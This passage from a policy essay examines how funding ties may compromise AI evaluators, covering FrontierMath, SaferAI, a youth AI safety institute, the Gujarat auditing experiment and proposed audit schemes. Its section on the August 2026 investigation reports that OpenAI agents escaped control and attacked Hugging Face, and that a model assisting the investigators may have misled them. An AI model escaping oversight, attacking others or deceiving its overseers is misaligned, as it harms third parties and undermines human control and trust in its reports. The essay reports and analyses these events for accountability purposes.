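Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic and is now its president. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, she and Karnofsky are married, and he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Neither claim is confirmed, and the essay is unreliable on some other facts. It reports finding no evidence that Karnofsky's job had affected Coefficient's grants, but objects that no mechanism prevents this.

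According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties in August 2017, five months after it announced the OpenAI grant. It also removed most of its old disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, but kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure appears to be one of these.

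### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models, without naming its sponsor. On 20 December OpenAI presented its model o3, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the first four versions had not mentioned.

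The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the funding in January 2025. Its author, whom Fortune (2025) identified as an Epoch contractor, complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

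Epoch's two accounts of the contract differ. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later wrote that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and needed permission only to name OpenAI publicly. It asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity and its access. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them.

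Neither party has published the price. Epoch's list of funders gives amounts for most donations but none for contracts with companies. One reader of the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million.

Critics' first main complaint was that OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could use the problems to compare experimental models and so guide its research, even if it never trained on them. The second was that people who read about o3's score had assumed that no company had seen the problems. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, added that Epoch's statements about the held-back set were muddled, because one official implied that the set already existed while another wrote that Epoch was still preparing it.

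Epoch's later results are evidence that OpenAI did not control Epoch's scores. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Epoch ran its own test of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Epoch got 11% for a smaller model, o3-mini, where OpenAI claimed over 32%.

The gaps do not prove that OpenAI's figures were false. OpenAI's original results for o3 included a lower bound close to Epoch's 10%, and the company used a lot of computing power to reach the higher figure. The public version of o3 may also have been weaker. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives another possible reason, which is that OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. This cannot explain the whole gap for o3 if the larger set contains the smaller one. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, which is 15.5% of 290 even if o3 failed every additional problem.

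The contract's documented effect was therefore to keep information from mathematicians and the public for over a month. That information would have affected how they judged the benchmark, and perhaps whether the mathematicians worked on it.

Epoch has since become more open about its ties to AI developers, though it may now have more of them than it had in 2024. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding before they take part, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* carries a notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch also lists two more OpenAI contracts in 2026, one to audit FrontierMath's data, and paid work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

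### SaferAI's ratings and Jaan Tallinn

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* questions whether SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk, is independent of Anthropic. According to the essay, Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer. The essay adds that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the method behind the ratings, in which Anthropic consistently comes first. It includes no reply from SaferAI or Tallinn. The essay's claims are unconfirmed and need checking against SaferAI's accounts and Anthropic's announcements.

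The essay also reports evidence against capture. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which a rater who wanted to please an investor in Anthropic would probably not have done. But the word "equivalent" suggests that SaferAI had changed its scale, and stricter criteria may have lowered every company's score. Anthropic's rank also did not fall, and customers and legislators probably care more about its rank than its score.

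Anthropic may deserve its first place in SaferAI's ratings. Someone with no ties to the companies could test this by applying SaferAI's 65 criteria to the same evidence without seeing the existing scores. If the new ratings also put Anthropic first, SaferAI's funding would be much less of a concern.

It is also unclear how Tallinn's money reached SaferAI. If it came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, other people recommended the grant, although Tallinn could still have overruled them. If he gave it directly, he chose the recipient himself. Epoch AI, which compares the models of competing companies, confirms in its list of funders that it received a direct gift of $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025, paid through a donor-advised fund.

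### The August 2026 report on OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

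OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by the investigators' estimate. That is more than three times the value MATS put on its gift from OpenAI. Stan linked the investigation to Coefficient's grant to Redwood. The link is fairly weak because two of the three investigators worked for METR, which does not list Coefficient among its supporters.

The agreement with OpenAI matters more than the funding. OpenAI set the period under investigation (26 June to 13 July) and requested one of the seven agreed questions. It could redact any non-public information, although the investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms. The agreement excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, so the investigators could tell the public what the agents had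 done but not whether OpenAI had been careless. Greenblatt (2026) repeated these exclusions in Redwood's summary.

US Senator Richard Blumenthal complained about the terms in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September. Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had provided data from only one week, and he asked whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests. The formal period was longer, but the investigators confirm that nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Blumenthal also pointed to nearly 20,000 messages, apparently from OpenAI's agents, that other researchers had found on a German website. The agreed scope did not cover whether the July incident was part of a wider pattern. Blumenthal was promoting a bill to make independent audits mandatory, which gave him a reason to stress the weaknesses of a voluntary investigation.

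Within the agreed scope, OpenAI seems to have been generous with access. The investigators had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. The number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300, and the investigators estimate that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI wanted to hide what its agents had done that week. However, it still avoided an outside judgement on its safeguards, which might have been more embarrassing.

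OpenAI's review changed the report. The investigators' private version contained over 100 passages of the agents' unedited reasoning, but OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and state that the report marks any important redactions. Outsiders cannot compare the two versions to see whether the changes in emphasis and tone made the report milder. A public list of the edits that involved no confidential information would help.

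The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave the model much of the analysis. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An investigator with a suitable model from another company could have checked some of this work.

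### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews media and technology for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test AI products that children use. In the launch announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as funders, alongside several investors and the Walton Family Foundation. Geoffrey Fowler, a former newspaper columnist who joined the Institute, also named the two AI funders in a statement that Gruber (2026) quoted in a sceptical blog post. Common Sense Media says on the Institute's website that some funders make products the Institute tests.

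The Institute started with a budget of $20 million a year, according to a CNN report on KRDO's website. Common Sense Media has not said in its announcement or on the Institute's website how much each funder gives, so it is unclear whether the three companies and foundations from the industry provide a small part of the budget or most of it. If they provide most of it, the Institute would find it much harder to offend them.

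Common Sense Media promises that the Institute has full editorial control and that funders have no say in its research. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders from the advisory board, but the announcement mentions no similar rule for the staff who test the products.

Common Sense Media's relationship with OpenAI began well before the Institute. In January 2024 the two organisations agreed to work together on AI guidelines and educational materials for families, according to THE Journal's *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). On 9 January 2026 they merged two competing Californian ballot measures on children's use of AI into one they both supported. The OpenAI Foundation appeared as a funder of the Institute four months later.

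Common Sense Media wrote the joint measure, so OpenAI may have made most of the concessions, although a critic could see the merger of the two proposals as a campaign group giving way to a future donor. Comparing the joint text with the original proposals would show which side gave up more, but not whether the two sides discussed money at the time.

Common Sense Media's product ratings do not clearly favour its funders. According to Tech Policy Press, it has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". Among products from companies that do not fund the Institute, it rated Google's Gemini product for schools "high risk" and xAI's Grok "unacceptable risk". Four ratings are too few to reveal a bias, and the products may well differ in safety.

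A better test would look at how ratings change after the funding began. If F is the average risk rating of funders' products and N is the average for other products, the effect of the money could be estimated as

(F after − F before) − (N after − N before)

A negative result would mean that funders' ratings had improved more than other companies'. Researchers would still have to check whether the funders' products had become safer. They would also need to treat ChatGPT separately, because Common Sense Media was already working with OpenAI in 2024 and its earlier ratings may not be a neutral starting point.

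### What case histories can establish

Case histories are useful for showing how funders can exert influence. For example, Epoch's public statements in November 2024 gave little indication that its contract barred it from naming its sponsor.

Proving that a funder changed a particular finding is much harder, and none of these five cases proves it. The Institute's ratings may eventually allow a comparison over time, but the grant to OpenAI does not, because it happened only once.

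Case histories also cannot show how common influence is, because disputes do not become public at random. Suppose that funders improperly influence 10 out of 100 organisations. If one in ten of these cases becomes public and one in fifty of the other 90 organisations is falsely accused, there would be on average 1 real case and 1.8 false ones, so influence would be real in 36% of the public disputes. If influence is well hidden, so that only one in fifty real cases becomes public, and one in ten of the innocent organisations is accused, the share falls to 2%, although the true rate of influence is still 10%.

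Openness can worsen this bias, as it does in studies that map funding. Critics could examine the August investigation in detail because METR published its terms and admitted its worries.

Researchers could reduce the bias by starting with complete lists of funding relationships instead of complaints. Epoch's list of contracts would be a useful start, because it includes work for several developers that has attracted much less attention than FrontierMath. Auditors with access to contracts and bank records would be more likely to find the ties that such lists omit.

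## Paying the auditor: studies from other industries and arrangements proposed for AI

A randomised experiment can show what an organisation would have reported if somebody else had paid, which none of the disputed cases does. The best one on auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when about half of 473 industrial plants no longer chose or paid their pollution auditors, and compares the results with those from the other half.

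### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have an annual audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. In the system that Duflo and colleagues studied, the plant hired and paid the auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

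Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At these prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the 233 plants in the reformed system, and a central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

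The other 240 plants kept the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of these plants too. The table gives the results for all pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
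| Difference, which the study treats as false reports | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, which would attract less attention than very low ones. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges found that 59% of readings were above the limit, while the auditors reported 7%. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

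Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the reformed system. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It rarely threatened to close a plant slightly over the limit, but it ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of its actions over readings above ten times the limit.

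The pollution result is less certain than the result on false reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings from several plants in the usual system, and capping those readings reduces the effect to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to think the readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the rules before.

### Why the parts of the reform cannot be separated

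The researchers tested the reform as a single package because they had too few plants to test each part. They also expected some parts to fail alone. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a false report wins the auditor future business worth b and saves work worth c, and that with probability q a re-check exposes it and costs the auditor L. An auditor who cares only about money will file the false report if

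b + c > qL

Random assignment brings b close to zero, because the plant cannot offer the auditor next year's contract. Re-checks raise q, and better pay raises L, because the auditor has a more valuable job to lose. By the study's estimate, an honest audit cost about 26,000 rupees more than one without measurements. If b is zero and q is 0.2, a false report is unprofitable only if L exceeds 130,000 rupees, nearly three audit fees. If the plant could also offer future business worth 26,000 rupees, L would have to be twice as large. Without re-checks, q is zero, and an auditor could keep any increase in pay while still filing false reports.

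The average increase in pay, 21,000 rupees, did not cover the cost of the extra work, so higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the more honest reporting. The bonus probably helped, because reported pollution in the reformed system jumped when it began. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants in the usual system after a re-check at one of their clients. But the experiment did not randomise the bonus or the re-checks separately, and it does not isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. It supports the whole package, which is a more demanding reform than moving fees into a pool.

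Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The research funder 3ie reports that the regulator had approved changes to the scheme in 2012 and that the revised version cites the study. The regulator evidently considered the reform practical. It may not keep working over many years, though, because auditors and re-checkers who get to know each other could begin to collude, a danger that Duflo and colleagues acknowledged.

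### Drug trials, credit ratings and academic ethics

Evidence from other fields mostly comes from comparing sponsored and unsponsored work without random assignment. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined the evidence on drug and medical device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to find the product effective and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Common flaws of method, such as poor randomisation, did not explain the difference.

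A drug manufacturer can influence the evidence without interfering in a trial, for example by comparing its product with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also sponsor trials mainly when it has good reason to expect success. An AI developer can do the same, for instance by inviting an evaluator to run a sound test on a risk where its model does well.

Credit ratings offer a closer comparison with auditing, because the company that issues a bond often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. A general difference in optimism between the two agencies would not explain why the gap grew with the money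 involved.

Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, compared two teams within one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged certain complex debts more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings, and the size of the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. An organisation can therefore publish a flattering result even when some of its staff have made a more accurate assessment.

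The AI equivalent of a rating paid for by investors would be an audit paid for by insurers or investors, who lose money if the audit is wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, had donated to AVERI, an institute that OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote AI audits. Brundage also expects investors to demand audits before they put billions into developers. But insurers care about the claims they might have to pay, so they have little financial reason to look for a catastrophe too large to insure.

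The evidence on technology companies and academic AI ethics is weaker. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares these companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and documents financial ties between the companies and computer scientists. The comparison shows how funding might influence a field, but it does not test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions from similar unfunded researchers.

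### What differs in AI

The figure of 29% false reports should not be applied to AI evaluators. Many of Gujarat's auditors appear to have invented readings, and nothing suggests that METR or Apollo does so. The more likely danger in AI is that an evaluator interprets results too gently or leaves out a test.

Re-checks would catch such problems less reliably than they catch an invented reading. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating an AI test may require a nearly identical version of the model and every detail of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. Models also give varying answers to the same question, though pollution varies too, and the researchers handled that by averaging many readings. Re-checks should therefore work for standard AI tests with many questions,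 but less well for an open-ended investigation like the one at OpenAI in August 2026.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat's experiment involved 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, whereas the Forum says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. If only three can do a particular job, a developer may know all of them well and expect to be assigned each of them again soon. Evaluators need time to learn how a company works, so assignments might have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors.

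The plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An accurate report on an AI model may change little if nobody can act on it.

### Who would control the assessor

The table compares the main arrangements for AI with the reformed system in Gujarat. Cells are blank where the descriptions cited here do not give a clear answer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who can dismiss the assessor |
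|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Reports go to the regulator | The regulator, by striking off the auditor |
| Pooled assessment fund | The fund | Developers, perhaps with donors | | The fund |
| Compulsory levy | Whoever the law names | Developers | Whoever the law names | Whoever the law names |
| Government evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | The government | The government |
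| Audit under Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Ordinarily the developer | | Ordinarily the developer |
| Registry of auditors, on its own | The developer, from a list | The developer | | The developer, or the registry if it can remove auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer invites them | The developer (Apollo) or donors (METR) | The evaluator, after the developer's redactions | The developer, unless the contract prevents it |
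| Inspection prize | An independent supervisor volunteers, and the developer must agree | Donors, through the prize | | The developer can refuse an inspection |

### A pooled fund or a levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Five such developers would contribute $50 million to $250 million in total, and even the lower figure could support a serious evaluator.

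An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set standards for assessors and move them to another company after a fixed period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. These rules matter because rotation alone achieved little in Gujarat, where auditors already had to leave a plant after three years.

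The developers could still control the fund by threatening to leave it. Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund's outside administrator as a precedent, but the developers' own Forum had taken over that fund by the time they wrote. The fund also supported Apollo, although Apollo's policy is not to accept grants from organisations it evaluates. Apollo may consider a pooled fund separate enough from its contributors, or it may have received the grant before adopting the policy.

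Supporters can reply that even an imperfect pool can be better than a direct contract. A developer that left the pool would have to explain why, and the others could continue without it. This protects an assessor if one developer objects to its findings, but not if all of them do.

If a levy were compulsory, developers could not threaten to leave. The law could fix the rate and the duration, so that an unwelcome report did not reduce the next payment. The objection is that developers would then lobby the government over the rate and the choice of administrator, and a hostile government could divert the money. An independent board and a rate fixed for several years would make both harder.

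The Gujarat experiment does not show how well either version would work, because the researchers raised the money for its central pool and the plants paid nothing for the reformed audits. A levy on developers would be a new test of whether assessors stay honest when companies supply the money but cannot direct it.

### Government evaluators

Governments can pay for evaluations from taxes and choose their own evaluators. They can also use tests that others build. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish tests developed by governments, government contractors, outsiders with grants and AI companies. A government could, for example, commission a test from a university and have its own staff run it.

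The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, to run compulsory tests on AI models before their release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so developers would benefit if CAISI had too few staff. The Institute nonetheless suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

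Voluntary government tests have the same weakness, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out. Giving the evaluators more power could address this, but they would also need the staff to use it. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give CAISI $100 million a year. That would be $20 million to evaluate each of five developers if it were divided equally, although CAISI would also have other work.

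Publicly funded organisations depend on political support. Founders Pledge says that support for the UK's AI Security Institute has weakened under the current government, and that what took years to build could quickly disappear. Founders Pledge makes grants in this area, so it has some reason to stress the danger. But its general point is sound, because a government that wants investment from AI companies may not welcome a critical report from its own staff.

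The Gujarat researchers also tested more frequent inspections by the regulator. Their project report, reproduced by Grantome, concludes that the inspections improved compliance modestly and at a high cost, because the regulator had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. Randomly re-checking private auditors may therefore be a better use of a small government team than repeating every assessment.

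### Statutory audits and registries

The yearly audits that SB 315 will require in Illinois resemble the usual system in Gujarat, because the developer apparently hires the auditor. They are also narrow. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, they assess whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

One argument for SB 315 is that a mandatory audit is better than one the developer can cancel. The law will also create regular work for auditors, and legislators can tighten it once there are enough auditors. Illinois could keep private audits and later add random assignment or re-checks, as Gujarat did.

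The draft Great American AI Act goes further by having CAISI license auditors, who would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. The draft would not force companies to follow an auditor's recommendations, although a congressional aide told Transformer that the final bill would. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which would prevent Illinois and others from making their rules stricter. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

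A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports a similar federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, and points out that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But these companies usually hire and pay the auditor. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party did the same. A licensed auditor can lose its licence, but the client can still reward leniency with another contract.

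California's auditor registry also needs somebody to look for bad audits. A public list helps people find auditors and complain about them, and removal from the list could be a serious punishment. But false reports were common in Gujarat even though the state certified its auditors and threatened to strike them off.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such a body, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Congress created that board in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had also paid its auditor millions in consulting fees. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the American financial regulator argued that companies should also have to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this. In the model above, such an overseer raises q and L but leaves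 b unchanged, so its inspections have to be frequent and its penalties large.

### Embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would reverse one part of Gujarat's reform, because each company picks its own evaluators. Working closely with a company may also change an evaluator's judgement, even when money plays no part. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms became much more accurate when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about a day at a plant on each visit, rather than months sharing an office with its managers.

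Defenders of embedding can answer that an evaluator working at a distance, even with perfect incentives, may never see the kind of evidence that METR found inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A sensible compromise would be to have an outside body appoint some of the embedded staff for fixed terms that the developer cannot shorten. A second evaluator could then repeat a randomly chosen part of their work.

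Encrypted testing may reduce the need for trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which each side kept its material hidden from the other. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing needed, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. However, Google's own services signed and verified the record of what had run, and the partners published only their method, not the model's score. The pilot shows that such a test is feasible on a small scale, but it gives the public no information about whether the model is safe.

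### The prize for inspections between developers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million, with no deadline, for organisations that start inspections between frontier developers. The inspections would cover dangers that arise before a model's release, such as theft from a laboratory or an AI system escaping from its test environment. According to Manifund, Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. The prize would reach its maximum if other funders gave $10 million.

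*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an independent, non-governmental organisation with experience of AI audits starts and leads the inspection on behalf of the public. It hires one AI developer as a contractor to help inspect another by supplying experts, computing power and AI systems. The developer under inspection agrees to take part to improve its security and earn trust. When two developers inspect each other, each inspection has its own set of these roles.

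This would ease the shortage of outside expertise. But competitors may make poor inspectors, because they might look for trade secrets or exaggerate a rival's faults. If the inspections go both ways, they might go easy on each other. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges that re-checked the readings had no plants of their own for the auditors to visit.

The supervisor is supposed to prevent this, and developers also have an interest in their rivals' security, since an escaped AI system could harm everyone. But the supervisor has a conflict of interest too, because it can win the prize only if at least one developer agrees to an inspection. That gives it a reason to offer lenient terms. The Fund could reduce this pressure by paying most of the costs in advance, and Manifund reports that it will consider grants to support planned inspections. The Fund could also make part of the prize depend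 on publishing the faults the inspectors found and whether the developer fixed them.

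## When donors' wealth is stock in AI companies

A levy would require AI developers to pay for outside assessment. Their founders and employees will also soon have much more money to donate, because Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company and its people have promised a large part of its stock to good causes. Hardly any of this wealth has been set aside for AI safety so far, and its value changes with the share price.

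### Anthropic's listing and pledges

The offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Trading began on 19 November. At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares it may still have to issue.

A month earlier, Anthropic had said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved, Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. Those shares are worth $75 billion at the listing value. The fund could give to nonprofits, pay groups of people directly, or address AI's effects on work. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not explained how it would govern the fund, who could receive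 money or when payments would begin, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so shares moved into it will not be under independent control. Unlike a foundation with its own trustees, the fund probably could not support a critic of Anthropic against the company's wishes.

Anthropic's board may also give the fund another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50%. The first threshold is about $124.50 a share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. At that price, the fund would hold 7% of a company worth $2.25 trillion, or about $158 billion. A 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund, so anyone hoping for its grants would have a strong interest in that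 rise.

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. That implies total holdings of $140 billion, of which they would keep about $4 billion each on average. The report gives no timetable for the gifts.

Anthropic also matches employees' donations of shares. It donates three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees, and one for each given by newer employees. About half of the staff take part, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add $53 billion. These figures appear to assume a share price of about $95. At the listing price, they total about $66 billion.

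These promises total about $253 billion, or 17% of the company. Anthropic put the proportion at roughly 20% in October, before it issued new shares.

### When employees can sell or give

Many employees will put their gifts into donor-advised funds. Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy, which offer the tax relief without the paperwork of a foundation. But employees cannot yet sell most of their shares. They could sell 10% on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days after making a plan before selling.

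These limits also affect charities, because many employees cannot give away most of their shares until spring 2027 either. The prospectus lets shareholders sell in stages, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of the 2027 financial year or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, which means mid-May 2027 at the latest. An organisation that hires people in January because it expects gifts may have to pay them from its reserves for months.

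### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is further along because it already owns its shares. It holds 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. Olson valued the stake at about $130 billion in October 2026, which implies a company value of $500 billion. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, used a company value of $850 billion in May, which makes the stake worth about $220 billion. OpenAI hopes to list its shares in 2027, so for now these are private valuations.

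In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants (Beaty, 2026), less than 0.5% of the $220 billion. By late September it had reportedly paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes.

AI safety falls under the Foundation's "AI resilience" programme, one of three priorities alongside life sciences and civil society. Manifund could find only three publicly named people on the resilience team, and no way for safety groups to apply. The team was still recruiting a programme officer for the safety of AI models in November. The slow start could be due to a shortage of staff or, less innocently, to reluctance to pay for scrutiny. Either would leave safety groups without money.

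The Foundation also has a conflict of interest that ordinary donors do not. A grantee that found serious faults in OpenAI's models could reduce the value of the Foundation's main asset and embarrass the board it appoints. The Foundation could answer that it has a duty to find such faults, since it controls the company. If it funds groups that test OpenAI's models and publish what they find, those grants will be better evidence than either argument of how it handles this conflict.

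### Pledged, transferred and spent

The table separates promises from money already transferred. Amounts for Anthropic are valued at the listing price. Cells are blank where the cited reports give no figure.

| Source | Pledged or held | Transferred | Spent | For AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75B | Reports differ | | None announced |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112B | | | |
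| Anthropic's employees | About $20B | | | |
| Anthropic's match | About $46B | | | |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $220B (May valuation) | Already owns the shares | Nearly $200M by late September | Part of $130M+ in grants, still unlisted in November |

UA.News reports that the Public Benefit Fund has already received its shares, but at about the same time the Associated Press described the 5% as something Anthropic "already plans to dedicate". Whether the shares have been transferred matters less than it would for a foundation, because Anthropic owns the fund.

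The fund does not look like a major source of money for independent safety work. Anthropic says its AI safety research will continue inside the company, and the main use it has suggested for the fund is helping workers affected by AI, to which it has committed $200 million. The fund could give away billions of dollars a year and may still support some outside safety groups, but Anthropic has not promised that it will.

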